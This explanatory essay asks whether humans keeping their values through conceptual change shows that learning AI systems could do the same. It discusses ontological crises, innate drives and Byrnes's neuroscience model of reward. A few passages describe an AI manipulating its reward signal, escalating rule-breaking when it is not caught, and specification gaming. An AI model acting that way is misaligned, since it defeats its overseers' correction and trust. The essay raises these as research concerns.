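# Innate drives, stable human values and the comparison with AI training

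## The argument from human development and the objection to it

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. This is difficult partly because a system that keeps learning will revise its picture of the world, and a goal that made sense in the old picture may have no clear meaning in the new one. Some researchers are encouraged by the fact that people go through such revisions from infancy onward and still care about much the same things, such as food, company and the people close to them. They argue that this shows a learning mind can keep its values while its concepts change. Critics answer that a child's values are kept stable with the help of hunger, pain and loneliness, which arise in parts of the brain that learning leaves roughly unchanged and which continue to reward and punish the child whatever the child comes to believe. They say AI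 training leaves nothing comparable in place.

### Basic terms

The dispute uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. A toddler who likes milk sorts the kitchen into cups, a fridge, milk and so on, and this stock of concepts is an *ontology*. The toddler also knows that the fridge door opens, then the carton comes out, then the cup fills. Such expectations, stated in the concepts of the ontology, make up a *world model*.

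A hungry child likes the taste of milk without being taught to. The rule that makes some events feel good and others bad acts as a *reward function*, which trains a learner by scoring what happens to it. This rule is in place before learning starts. After a few weeks, the child brightens when a parent walks toward the fridge, before any milk arrives, because the child's estimate of how much reward is coming has gone up. This learned estimate is called a *value function*.

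In AI, the programmers supply the score. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gives the examples of points in an Atari game and wins at chess. She notes that even language models are trained toward a simple goal, predicting the next few words of a text.

The toddler will later learn that milk comes from cows, and then that it is fat and protein suspended in water. The child's ontology will have changed twice, but milk will taste the same. This is an easier case than goals that refer to things in the world, because the taste never depended on any theory of milk.

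### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the hard case for machines, an *ontological crisis*. De Blanc's agent has a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every state of the world as the agent's ontology describes it. Suppose the agent knows classical physics and has the goal of holding a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the motion of atoms, so the goal is easy to state. If quantum mechanics then replaces classical physics in the agent's ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them at all. The utility function no longer has the input it needs, and the agent cannot rank its plans until it has a translation of the goal into the new ontology.

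De Blanc's remedy is to translate backwards. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U takes states of O₀ and returns numbers. If a map φ turns each state of O₁ into states of O₀, the agent can value a new state by first mapping it back and then applying U. Old and new states rarely match one to one, so φ returns probabilities, and the utility of a new state s is an average over the old states o it might correspond to:

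U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U(o)

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map from old to new and looks for the pair that lets each model best simulate the other. The same action should lead to corresponding states, and corresponding states should produce the same sensor readings. De Blanc quantifies the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

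De Blanc tested the method on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program ran ten times from random starting points. The best result matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old inner places. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, which is the answer most people would give.

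De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. Thomas Colthurst (2013) points out in a short commentary that the agent must also have side information about how its actions shift the probabilities in both ontologies. De Blanc also assumes that the agent's sensors and available movements stay the same throughout, which connects the two descriptions of the corridor. So even this method relies on something fixed, though it is the agent's means of sensing and acting on the world rather than a judge of good and bad.

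De Blanc considers a way to avoid the whole problem. A designer could define the goal over the agent's percepts, its raw inputs, since the set of possible inputs does not change when the theory behind them does. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, works like this and maximizes the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. De Blanc adds that humans and other animals rely on such a signal in part, but not entirely. At the end of the paper, de Blanc notes that humans face ontological crises too and suggests that researchers find out how people reinterpret their values when they do, a suggestion that others later took up.

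### The developmental existence proof

Others had already suggested that machines might acquire values as children do. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) mentions proposals to let artificial agents learn values during development because programming values in directly is so hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called one version "associative value accretion". *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes an AI that starts with some machinery for forming new values and builds them up from experience, as humans appear to. Gopnik regards child-rearing as the human answer to the alignment problem, since every generation has to produce independent, intelligent beings who share its values to a fair degree.

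These are all suggestions about how to build something, whereas Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, make a claim about evidence. Their example is an old puzzle in the field: how to design a mind that cares about diamonds and continues to care about them when its understanding of physics changes. Turner observes that some people do care about diamonds. A real process involving their genome, brain and upbringing produced that caring, so a mechanism certainly exists. A design that exists only on paper offers no such guarantee. Turner and Pope want to know how the human learning process gives rise to values so that engineers can use the same principles without copying human beings, much as aircraft makers learned from birds without building feathered wings.

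Applied to conceptual change, this line of thought becomes the developmental existence proof. The numbered form is a reconstruction, since its proponents argue more loosely:

1. A person's concepts of the world change deeply between infancy and adulthood, and sometimes again later.
2. Many of the person's values persist through those changes.
3. People learn most of what they know during their lives.
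4. Therefore a learning system can keep its values through deep changes in its concepts.

The conclusion is only that a learning system can keep its values, not that a typical one will. It also provides no method for building one that does.

The depth of these changes is debatable. An adult who studies particle physics does not usually start thinking of friends as clouds of particles. Most people keep their everyday concepts of persons and objects and use physics when a problem requires it. If this is typical, people seldom undergo the wholesale replacement that de Blanc had in mind, and the best evidence for the first premise has to come from early childhood, when everyday concepts are forming.

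The word "values" in the second premise can also cover very different things. A believer who loses faith may stop wanting to please God but still want to be a good parent, so whether their values persisted depends on which ones are counted. Gopnik stresses that children change and even reject the values of those who raised them, and she regards this as a strength because each generation meets a somewhat different world. Her point is about how values pass between generations and doesn't settle how constant each person's values are over a lifetime, but it suggests that change in values is an ordinary part of growing up.

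The word "most" in the third premise implies that people do not learn the rest, and the objection starts there.

### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, stated a broad form of the objection in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, an essay on Read the Sequences. The title comes from a television story in which a spaceship captain pries a control lever off an alien ship and expects it to work on his own. Yudkowsky argues that loving and occasionally strict parents are a lever of this kind, because they work on a human child only through machinery that evolution has built to respond to them. He compares this to animals that grow thicker fur only in the cold. They need more genetic machinery than animals that grow it regardless, because they need a sensor for cold and a connection from the sensor to the fur. In the same way, a child's capacity to take up values from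 its surroundings is itself a complicated inheritance.

In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a chatroom conversation, the writer Scott Alexander asked why punishment teaches most children a real dislike of stealing, when alignment researchers expect an AI under similar training to learn only to avoid getting caught. Yudkowsky replied that children assemble their morality from a "prespecified parts list", and estimated how much information the list could hold. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs with four possibilities each, which is about 750 megabytes. If 90 percent of that is junk and a tenth of the rest concerns the wiring of the brain, 7.5 megabytes remain. Evolution filled that small space over an enormous number of generations. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small corrections to their internal connections, works differently and on far larger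 networks, and Yudkowsky expects it to produce nothing like the human list.

The figure is a rough guess, and it can also support the other side. Several commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* remarked that a few megabytes of learning rules, network layout and reward function is exactly what AI engineers write by hand. One added that the engineers' work corresponds to evolution and the training run to childhood. If so, engineers could in principle write a parts list of their own, but they would still have to know what to put on it.

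Yudkowsky's argument is about how values get into a mind. Inborn machinery might do this in childhood and then stop mattering. The objection to the developmental existence proof also requires some part of that machinery to keep working, unchanged, while the concepts around it change.

Kaj Sotala, who has written on defining human values for AI, described such a part in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an essay by Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2019). Sotala suspects that people's real core values are feelings: feeling loved or despised, safe or threatened, competent or useless. Subsystems of the brain compute these feelings, and Sotala guesses that they are partly sealed off from the rest of what a person knows, because someone who could easily reason themselves into feeling loved while others were plotting to kill them would be in danger. The computation might begin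 with something simple, such as an infant's inborn drive to make carers smile, and the smile detector might then develop into a richer sense of what being loved is like. Sotala thinks that even the adult version detects patterns in direct experience, such as a partner doing something the person has learned to associate with love.

On this account an ontology is a tool for predicting how to get more of those feelings. When the ontology changes, the feelings stay, and the person can work out again what to want. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that a landowner controlled all the space above the land, without limit. Once there were aeroplanes, every flight was a possible trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. People had thought of land as a flat area and now had to think in three dimensions. Sotala guesses that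 they settled the matter by asking what served their other interests. A plane high overhead does the owner no harm, and nobody could fly if every owner below had to agree.

TurnTrout asked how a person can judge whether a new worldview fulfils their values if those values are undefined during the crisis. Sotala replied that most crises never reach the core values. Sotala named one exception, when a person examines their own mind closely enough to challenge the assumptions of its subsystems, and said this "can get nasty for a while".

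Sotala offers no experiments and admits to having no good model of how the subsystems work. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, has since proposed a detailed one. Another problem is that Sotala's core values are feelings, which are close to the percept-based goals that de Blanc rejected. A parent wants the child to be well, not just to feel that the child is well. If only the feeling persists through conceptual change, what humans keep may not be the kind of value that AI designers hope to preserve.

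### Three claims in one objection

A *fixed evaluator* is any source of reward or correction that stays the same while the learner's concepts change. With this term the objection divides into three claims:

- Humans have a fixed evaluator.
- The fixed evaluator is what keeps human values stable.
- AI systems have no equivalent.

The objection needs all of them, and they call for different evidence.

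Whether humans have a fixed evaluator is a question for biology. Researchers can examine brain anatomy to see whether the circuits for hunger, pain or affection are separate from those that learn, and they can study newborns to see what works before much learning has taken place. Any answer also has to specify how fixed the evaluator is. Sotala himself reports a complication. When adults praise a child for sharing toys, after a while the child shares gladly without praise, as if the reward function itself had changed. Sotala later leaned toward another reading, in which a small set of basic desires stays fixed and everything else is strategy that a person can drop. For example, an athlete whose identity rests on sport can eventually build a life on something else after a disabling injury.

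Showing that humans have such an evaluator would not prove that their values depend on it. To establish this dependence, researchers need cases in which either the evaluator or the learned concepts change while the other stays the same. Experimenters can create such cases in animals, but in people they arise through illness, injury, severe neglect or an upheaval in belief. Researchers must also rule out other explanations, such as values settling in childhood and then staying fixed. One commenter on the Alexander and Yudkowsky conversation argues instead that an inner reward function continues to drive learning throughout life, citing the heritability of adult traits, shifts in culture, and the way adults fall back into childhood roles when they visit their families. This evidence is suggestive at best. Heritability does not reveal which part of the brain the genes act through. Differences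 in how people behave in different company are weak evidence for stable values, though they suggest that a constant evaluator can coexist with changing habits.

Another rival explanation for steady human conduct is social pressure from laws, customs and other people's expectations. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes AI systems as unconstrained by social norms and institutions. If such constraints do much to keep human conduct steady, inborn drives may deserve less of the credit.

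The claim that AI systems have no equivalent needs careful wording, because a reinforcement learner does have a reward function, and AIXI's reward channel stays the same however much AIXI learns. The same commenter points out that programmers control an AI's reward function far more fully than parents control a child's, which is in the child's own head and may make defiance pleasant hundreds of times a day. So the claim has to be that the fixed part of AI training rewards the wrong events, stops acting once training ends, or fails when a capable system learns to manipulate it. The evidence for this comes from how developers train their models and what happens to a trained model's values when its circumstances change or further training begins.

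## How a fixed evaluator could keep learned values in place

A baby has inborn drives before it has many concepts, yet those drives later give value to chocolate, a promotion or a friend's good opinion. If a fixed evaluator keeps human values stable, we need to explain how the evaluator becomes attached to such things and why the attachment survives when the concepts change. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist now at the Astera Institute, has developed a detailed hypothesis that draws on neuroscience, everyday experience and reinforcement learning. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, described Byrnes's hypothesis in *Asterisk* magazine. He finds support for it in neuroscience but calls it "far from validated in its details".

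### Two systems with separate senses

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system, according to how each gets its content. The learning system includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum and takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. Byrnes thinks that its connections start out more or less random, so its early output is useless, and that experience gradually turns it into a world model and a set of skills. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes determine most of its wiring. It runs reflexes, releases hormones and sends the learning system the signals that train it. Marblestone describes the steering system as "relatively static", with far less capacity to rewire itself than the cortex. He thinks the division fits the finding that an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types is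 in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.

Each system gets its own information from the senses. Signals from the eyes go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a small structure in the brainstem. Taste signals go to both an area of the cortex and a cluster of cells in the medulla, at the base of the brain. Byrnes thinks the brain could not work without both sets of signals. For example, a mouse runs when a dark shape grows larger overhead, because such a shape often means that a bird is diving. This reaction has to be inborn, because a mouse that had to learn it would probably die first. Evolution could not have attached the reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex finds its own patterns in what the animal sees. Which cortical neurons will come to represent a growing dark shape, if any do, is unpredictable. The wiring of the colliculus is predictable, so a crude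 detector there can connect directly to the circuit for running away.

This second route from the senses bypasses the ontology, so the signal from the tongue to the medulla stays the same no matter how the toddler's idea of milk changes.

The steering system combines signals like this with information about the body's state to produce reward. Byrnes uses differences in reward to explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may learn in much the same way, but a squirrel gets reward for burying nuts and a human for gaining status. Similarly, one learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

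### How a prediction can set off an inborn reaction

Reward often comes too late to guide the action that produces it. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, part of a series of posts on brain-like AI, Byrnes describes feeling cold downstairs and deciding to fetch a sweater. He gets the pleasure of warmth only once the sweater is on, so something else has to keep him climbing the stairs for the thirty seconds before that.

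Byrnes explains this with a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and neighbouring regions, including part of the amygdala. Each receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict a particular steering-system signal. One might predict goosebumps, another tears, and another the release of a stress hormone. One of the assessors predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, so it is close to a value function.

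As Marblestone explains, a Thought Assessor may begin with inputs from many neurons in the learning system. Inputs that help it predict its signal stay connected, and the rest weaken. Suppose a group of cortical neurons is active whenever Byrnes thinks about his sweater. Warmth tends to follow, so the link from those neurons to the prediction of warmth grows stronger. This can happen without the neurons being labelled "sweater" or any gene specifying the concept.

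The model then runs as follows when the thought of the sweater comes up:

1. The cortex produces the thought, which includes a plan and its expected results.
2. The Thought Assessors turn it into a set of predictions, such as warmth soon and no pain.
3. The steering system combines these predictions with its own information, for instance that the body is cold, and produces an overall judgment of good or bad.
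4. If the judgment is good, the thought persists and guides action. If it is bad, the thought fades and another takes its place.

In the third step, the steering system often has no direct evidence about whether the plan is going well. Byrnes proposes that it then uses the Thought Assessor's prediction as its own output, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". A learned prediction can therefore set off an inborn reaction by itself. For example, expecting food can start the flow of digestive enzymes before the first bite, and being told there is a spider behind the chair can cause the same jolt as seeing one.

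At other times, direct evidence replaces the prediction. Byrnes calls this an override. An inborn circuit triggers the release of more enzymes if food arrives and there are too few, and stops the release if it has gone on for a long time and no food has come.

A Thought Assessor learns from the difference between what it predicted and what the steering system then did. During deferral, the steering system copies the prediction, so the error is zero. As long as the situation and the person's thoughts stay constant, the connections don't change, however often this happens. An override creates an error, which changes the connections.

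Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. Burns was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly calm, and afterwards he loved working near the ceiling. Byrnes suggests that the learned predictions kept triggering fear for as long as the boy stood there, but an inborn circuit eventually shut down the draining reaction because nothing was happening. He thinks the gap between predicted fear and enforced calm then retrained the predictions. Byrnes calls this "speculation piled on top of speculation", and a remembered anecdote cannot show which circuits were involved.

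### What happens when a concept splits

A simple rule for learning from such errors is:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the learned value of a concept, r is the reward that comes with it, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Each encounter moves V part of the way towards r.

Suppose a toddler has a single concept for all white drinks. About four in five of these drinks have been cow's milk, which the toddler's taste circuits reward with 1, and the rest have been an unsweetened soya drink, which earns 0. The toddler therefore gives the concept a value of 0.8. When the toddler learns to tell the cartons apart, the concept splits into B (cow's milk) and C (soya drink). The learning rate is 0.2.

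The new concepts need starting values. They might both start at 0, meaning the child has no feelings about them yet, or they might both inherit 0.8 from the old concept.

| Concept and starting value | After 5 encounters | After 10 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| B (reward 1), starting at 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| C (reward 0), starting at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (reward 1), starting at 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| C (reward 0), starting at 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

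From either starting point, the child soon wants milk and has little interest in soya. Each encounter leaves 1 − α, or 80 percent, of the distance between V and r, so the starting value matters less and less. After n encounters, 0.8ⁿ of the original distance remains, which is about half after three.

De Blanc's agent needed a translation from its old ontology to its new one before it could rank its plans. The toddler can manage with a poor translation or none, because tasting the drinks corrects the mistake.

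Without the evaluator, no reward corrects V, so both concepts keep their starting values. If they started at 0, the child has lost interest in milk, and if they inherited 0.8, the child will go on wanting soya as much as milk. The outcome depends entirely on how the learner sets the values of new concepts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers an AI whose desires no longer update. He suggests it might drop a confused old concept and form new ones that start out neutral, which would leave it indifferent to the things it used to care about.

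The toddler used to want every white drink and now wants only milk, so the learned value has changed, but the inborn response to the taste has not. Whether the original value survived depends on whether it is described as a love of milk, which the toddler still has, or as a love of white drinks in general.

The evaluator never responds to some concepts. Suppose the child learns where milk comes from and forms a concept D, the contentment of a cow on a distant farm. Nothing the child tastes or feels depends on whether the cow is content. In standard reinforcement learning, no reward counts as a reward of 0, so the value of D would fall towards 0. Byrnes thinks the brain more often treats the absence of a reward as no information, which would leave the value of D unchanged. He points out that people do not remember a stubbed toe that hurt for forty seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for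 twenty, though they might if value were a running total of rewards. Either way, whether the cow is actually content has no effect on how much the child values its contentment.

D could still get its value from something that does have one. In temporal-difference learning, which Byrnes compares with his circuits, a later prediction can serve as the target for an earlier one. A child taught that contented cows give sweeter milk might come to value their contentment, just as the child is pleased when the fridge door opens. But this value would fade if the child found the milk tasted the same either way. To care about the cow for its own sake, the child would need an evaluator that responds to cows, or some source of value outside this mechanism.

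The mechanism works well for food, warmth and freedom from pain because the steering system can detect them. It is much less clear how it could work for friendship, reputation or the welfare of strangers.

### Why social values are harder to explain

The symbol grounding problem, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is the question of how abstract symbols connect with things in the world. Here, the problem is how inborn circuits can respond to concepts that a person learns only later. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. Much of the shame comes from the steering system, even though that system has no representation of a scientist, a colleague or a professional reputation.

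Alex Turner argues that genes cannot solve this problem by direct wiring. In Turner's example, engineers want to build an AI that cares about trees. Training will probably give the AI a concept of a tree, but nobody can write a program beforehand that will find the concept, because nobody knows which connections will hold it or how. Genes are in the same position with a human brain, so Turner concludes that they cannot specify a circuit that responds whenever a person thinks about death, family or someone of higher status. Nerve cells from the eye arrive at predictable places, however, so genes can specify circuits attached to the senses, and an inborn detector for cute faces is possible.

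In one of Turner's examples, a person learns that animals are made of cells. No inborn circuit can detect that the person's ontology has grown and start a ready-made procedure for updating their values. If Turner is right, humans have no special inborn mechanism for ontological crises, so whatever stability their values have must come from simpler inborn signals and general learning.

A possible loophole is that a concept might develop in roughly the same place in every brain. Turner replies that people who are born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked the place where sighted people represent other people would fail in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. Turner judged, without a formal calculation, that there was a less than 4 percent chance that evolution had found some way to read several interesting mental events, then raised the estimate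 to 8 percent after a discussion and later lowered it to 3 percent. Turner's conclusion covers only direct wiring. Some readers replied that evolution could use a crude inborn detector to train a better one, or could attach learning to bodily states that older control circuits already monitored.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised the same puzzle in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had wondered whether human emotions are an example of successful alignment. In his account, the brainstem directs a person to seek a successful mate, the cortex works out what success means in the modern world, and the original directive still has its effect. Sutskever replied that it is "really mysterious" how evolution encodes such high-level desires. A liking for the smell of food is easy to explain, since smell is a chemical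 signal that genes can connect to the brain's dopamine neurons. But no sensor detects social standing, so the brain has to infer it from a great deal of information. Sutskever is still sure that the desire for it is inborn, because even people with serious mental and emotional problems tend to have it.

Sutskever then speculated that evolution might have made activity at a particular location in the cortex rewarding, since its main regions lie in much the same places from person to person, but he explained that this is probably false. Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual areas. Sutskever agreed and added what he considers a stronger objection. Some children have had half of the brain removed, and their brain regions all end up in the remaining half. He said he knew of no good hypothesis.

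Turner and Sutskever agree about the obstacle, but Sutskever remains convinced that social desires are built in. Turner thinks evolution built in something simpler, from which those desires develop. Byrnes's proposal, published the year before Sutskever's interview, combines the two ideas.

### Learning to recognize people

Byrnes first applied the idea to imprinting in geese, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, nearly always its mother but sometimes a boot or a box, and follows it. Byrnes suggests that a simple inborn detector picks out anything roughly like a mother and uses it to train a Thought Assessor. After the critical period, the error signal drops permanently to zero and training stops. The gosling keeps a detailed, learned ability to recognize one particular goose, connected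 to an inborn urge to follow. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and says he has not read the research deeply enough to know whether it is correct.

The same kind of process might connect human drives to people. According to Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), the steering system contains crude detectors for human faces, voices, ways of walking and touch. These all switch on one signal, which Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species). He does not know where the signal is, but his best guess is a small group of cells in the hypothalamus.

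A Thought Assessor then learns to predict this signal, using the difference between its prediction and the actual signal as the training error. When a child sees its mother, the face detector switches the signal on. The child's cortex is also representing her voice, her name and the sound of her step, so the Thought Assessor learns to associate these with the signal. Eventually her name alone produces a strong prediction. Through deferral, that prediction switches on the signal while she is away, so an inborn circuit now responds to a concept the child had to learn.

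Marblestone points to an earlier model of this kind. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed that infants have a simple inborn sensitivity to one object making another move. Their model uses this cue to learn what hands look like. It then learns to work out where people are looking, using an inborn face detector and the assumption that people tend to look towards hands. The model suggests that crude cues can teach a learner much subtler concepts, though it concerns recognizing people and their actions rather than caring about people.

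Byrnes's hypothesis has to explain why the learned detector doesn't lose what it has learned when nobody is around. Suppose a child thinks of its absent mother and the learned detector predicts 0.8. With no face or voice in the room, the inborn detectors output 0. If the child's brain updated the learned detector after each thought like this, with a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction would fall to 0.09 after ten thoughts. Byrnes therefore proposes that the learned detector updates only when people are present. At other times its learning rate is zero, so it can still respond to thoughts about people but does not change. He lists several ways the brain might do this, perhaps with the chemical messenger acetylcholine, and says he does not know which is right.

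Taken literally, the rule means that the detector learns only when people are present. It would never get an example of something that is not a person, and could end up responding to everything. An example in the 2024 post suggests a solution. Its spider detector learns whenever a person is attending to what is in front of them and stops when they are remembering or imagining. If the person detector worked the same way, it could learn from seeing a chair that a chair is not a person, while thinking about an absent friend would leave it unchanged.

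### From recognizing people to caring about them

Caring how a person feels takes more than recognizing them. The steering system also needs some sign of that person's feelings. Byrnes suggests that it gets one by briefly reusing machinery that the brain has trained on its own feelings.

Over the years, a Thought Assessor learns to associate the cortex's representation of stress with a racing heart and other bodily signs of arousal. Suppose Byrnes looks at Zoe, an imaginary boss, who is tense. The signal for thinking of a person comes on, and for a fraction of a second his brain ignores sensations from his own body. His representations of feelings settle into whatever best fits Zoe, in this case stress. The Thought Assessor then predicts arousal. Because the signal for a person is on, the steering system can treat the prediction as information about Zoe. It can do this without a concept of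 a boss or an office, because arousal has a fixed meaning in its own circuits.

A further circuit could turn this into a motive. If the other person counts as a friend, signs of their pleasure are rewarding and signs of their suffering are unpleasant, an effect Byrnes later named Sympathy Reward. If the person counts as an enemy, the effect reverses. The proposed circuit therefore explains both compassion and spite, and an evaluator of this kind could hold a cruel value in place as firmly as a kind one.

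Byrnes considers the inborn detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and the brief reading of other people's feelings, and describes the specific social circuits as much more speculative. The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. Part of his argument is that he cannot think of any other way to build most social instincts if the rest of his model is right, which is weak evidence when so little is known about the circuits. In his discussion of symbol grounding, he accepts that the problem may have no solution within his model, in which case he would have to give up the idea that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch.

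The proposal also means that only part of the evaluator is fixed. When the steering system defers to a Thought Assessor, its output depends partly on what the person has learned. The fixed parts are the crude detectors and the rules that connect them to reward and learning. Marblestone mentions young songbirds as evidence that real reward signals can depend on learned content. The birds are born with a desire to copy, but they learn what to copy by memorizing an older bird's song. Their dopamine neurons then respond to how closely their own notes match the memory.

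### Omega and the aliens

The distant cow had no anchor because nothing the child sensed depended on it. In his 2025 post on sculpting desires, Byrnes tests his account of compassion on a more extreme case. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will get into the eye of an intelligent alien, so far away that the two could never affect each other in any ordinary way. In return, Omega will prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV. Nobody will ever find out. Byrnes says he would press the button.

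The offers then get worse each day. On the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens, and Byrnes's spouse would receive a small bubble tea. Byrnes would refuse, even though, again, nobody would ever know.

Byrnes compares himself with an AI in a laboratory whose reward depends only on what others can observe. The AI sometimes breaks a rule in a small way, is not caught, and achieves its goal. Reinforcement strengthens the habit, and the AI moves on to worse violations. Byrnes asks why pressing the button on the first day does not lead him to escalate in the same way.

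Byrnes answers that pressing the button would be unpleasant for him, because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant, as a stubbed toe is, even though he will never see them. For the AI, pressing it has no such downside unless someone catches it. Byrnes then asks why his displeasure doesn't wear off, since he has never met an alien and his inborn detectors might not respond to one if he did. He attributes this to the pause in learning. His brain learned about compassion from people who were physically present, and it does not unlearn it when he thinks about beings who are absent.

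In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes stands by what he wrote about this case, but now thinks he was wrong to generalize from it and associate pausing updates with being kind. His reward function stops him from pressing the button because it responds to the right thing, namely his belief about whether the aliens are happy. Pausing updates on its own produces "phobias and risk aversion".

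A pause in learning protects whatever a person has already learned, including mistakes such as phobias. The 2025 post describes a person for whom the mere idea of a spider causes strong arousal. Through deferral, the predicted reaction becomes the actual one, which then seems to confirm the prediction. The person may encounter thousands of harmless garden spiders without correcting the prediction.

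The Omega case is a thought experiment, and the only evidence is Byrnes's report of what he would do. People often become indifferent to distant suffering. Byrnes observes that people constantly choose, without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, and that the choice depends partly on which feels better. What people care about can also change. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay or because friends do.

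A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* goes further, arguing that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had the intuitions of a utilitarian, who counts everyone's happiness equally, but some people now feel them strongly. The commenter thinks that these people first learned the ideas as part of their world model and that repeated exposure then changed their value function. If so, Byrnes's refusal may come as much from what he has read as from his innate drives. Inborn compassion may still have made those ideas appealing, but it would not be enough to determine whom they cover.

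### Whether to keep updating

The toddler's liking for milk stays on track because each drink updates it, whereas the gosling's attachment lasts because it has stopped updating. Byrnes thinks both methods are risky, and he calls the choice between them "the visceral reaction updating dilemma".

If a learner keeps updating, its values move closer to whatever its evaluator actually rewards. This is harmless while the evaluator responds to the right things, but new technology can trigger the reward without them. A calorie-free sweetener activates the same taste circuits as sugar, so a child can learn to love it even though it provides no energy. An AI in this position would learn to exploit the flaws in its reward function, which is called specification gaming. The same updates that restore a learned value after a concept splits also teach the AI to exploit those flaws.

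If the learner stops updating its values, they still rest on concepts whose meaning keeps changing. Byrnes describes a concept such as human flourishing as a loose bundle of associations. As the learner discovers more about the world, these associations change, and a new situation may fit some of them but not others. He thinks a person in such a case would keep consulting their social instincts until they had a feeling about it. A learner without social instincts could not resolve the case this way.

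In 2026 Byrnes wrote that he finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He also thinks people already live with this dilemma and would even if advanced AI were impossible. If he has to choose, he mostly favours continuing to update, because that is how things already work for humans.

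## What is present at birth and how fixed it is

Byrnes's model depends on circuits that work before a child has learned much and stay roughly the same afterwards. Brain anatomy and newborn behaviour provide some evidence for such circuits, but drives change in strength as people grow up, and some inborn reactions fade within weeks.

### Cell types in the mouse brain

In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain. They sorted individual cells by the genes active in them and mapped where each type occurs. They found thousands of types, with the greatest variety deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types with modest local differences. Neuroscientists had long expected the neurons of the cortex to be especially varied, because it supports reasoning and language. Richard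 Masland, who had classified neurons in the retina, estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, interpret this as a sign that the brain has a learning system and a steering system. They compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of neuron types there. The relationship they describe is a power law:

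T = c · Nᵏ

Here T is the number of types, N is the number of neurons, c is a constant, and the exponent k determines how quickly T grows with N. The number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons in the learning system, where k is below 1, and faster in the steering system, where k is above 1. With made-up exponents, for example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about twice as many types if k were 0.3 and about 16 times as many if k were 1.2.

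Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what each system has to do. A region that learns its content can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding parameters. The same kind of cortex can process faces or music, depending on the signals it receives. An inborn behaviour, however, needs its own circuit. When an animal swallows, for example, a circuit in the medulla activates dozens of muscles in order and coordinates them with breathing so that food does not enter the airway. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the part of a tax program that spells out the rules case by case.

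This evidence about values is indirect, because specialized cells can serve functions unrelated to values, such as swallowing. The retina also has dozens of neuron types for processing light. An atlas based on gene activity cannot by itself show whether a cell makes an animal thirsty, moves its tongue or regulates its temperature. To find that out, experimenters have to switch the cells on or off in a living animal. The atlas that Chen and Macosko use for their main comparison also came from adult mice, so it does not show which differences are already present at birth.

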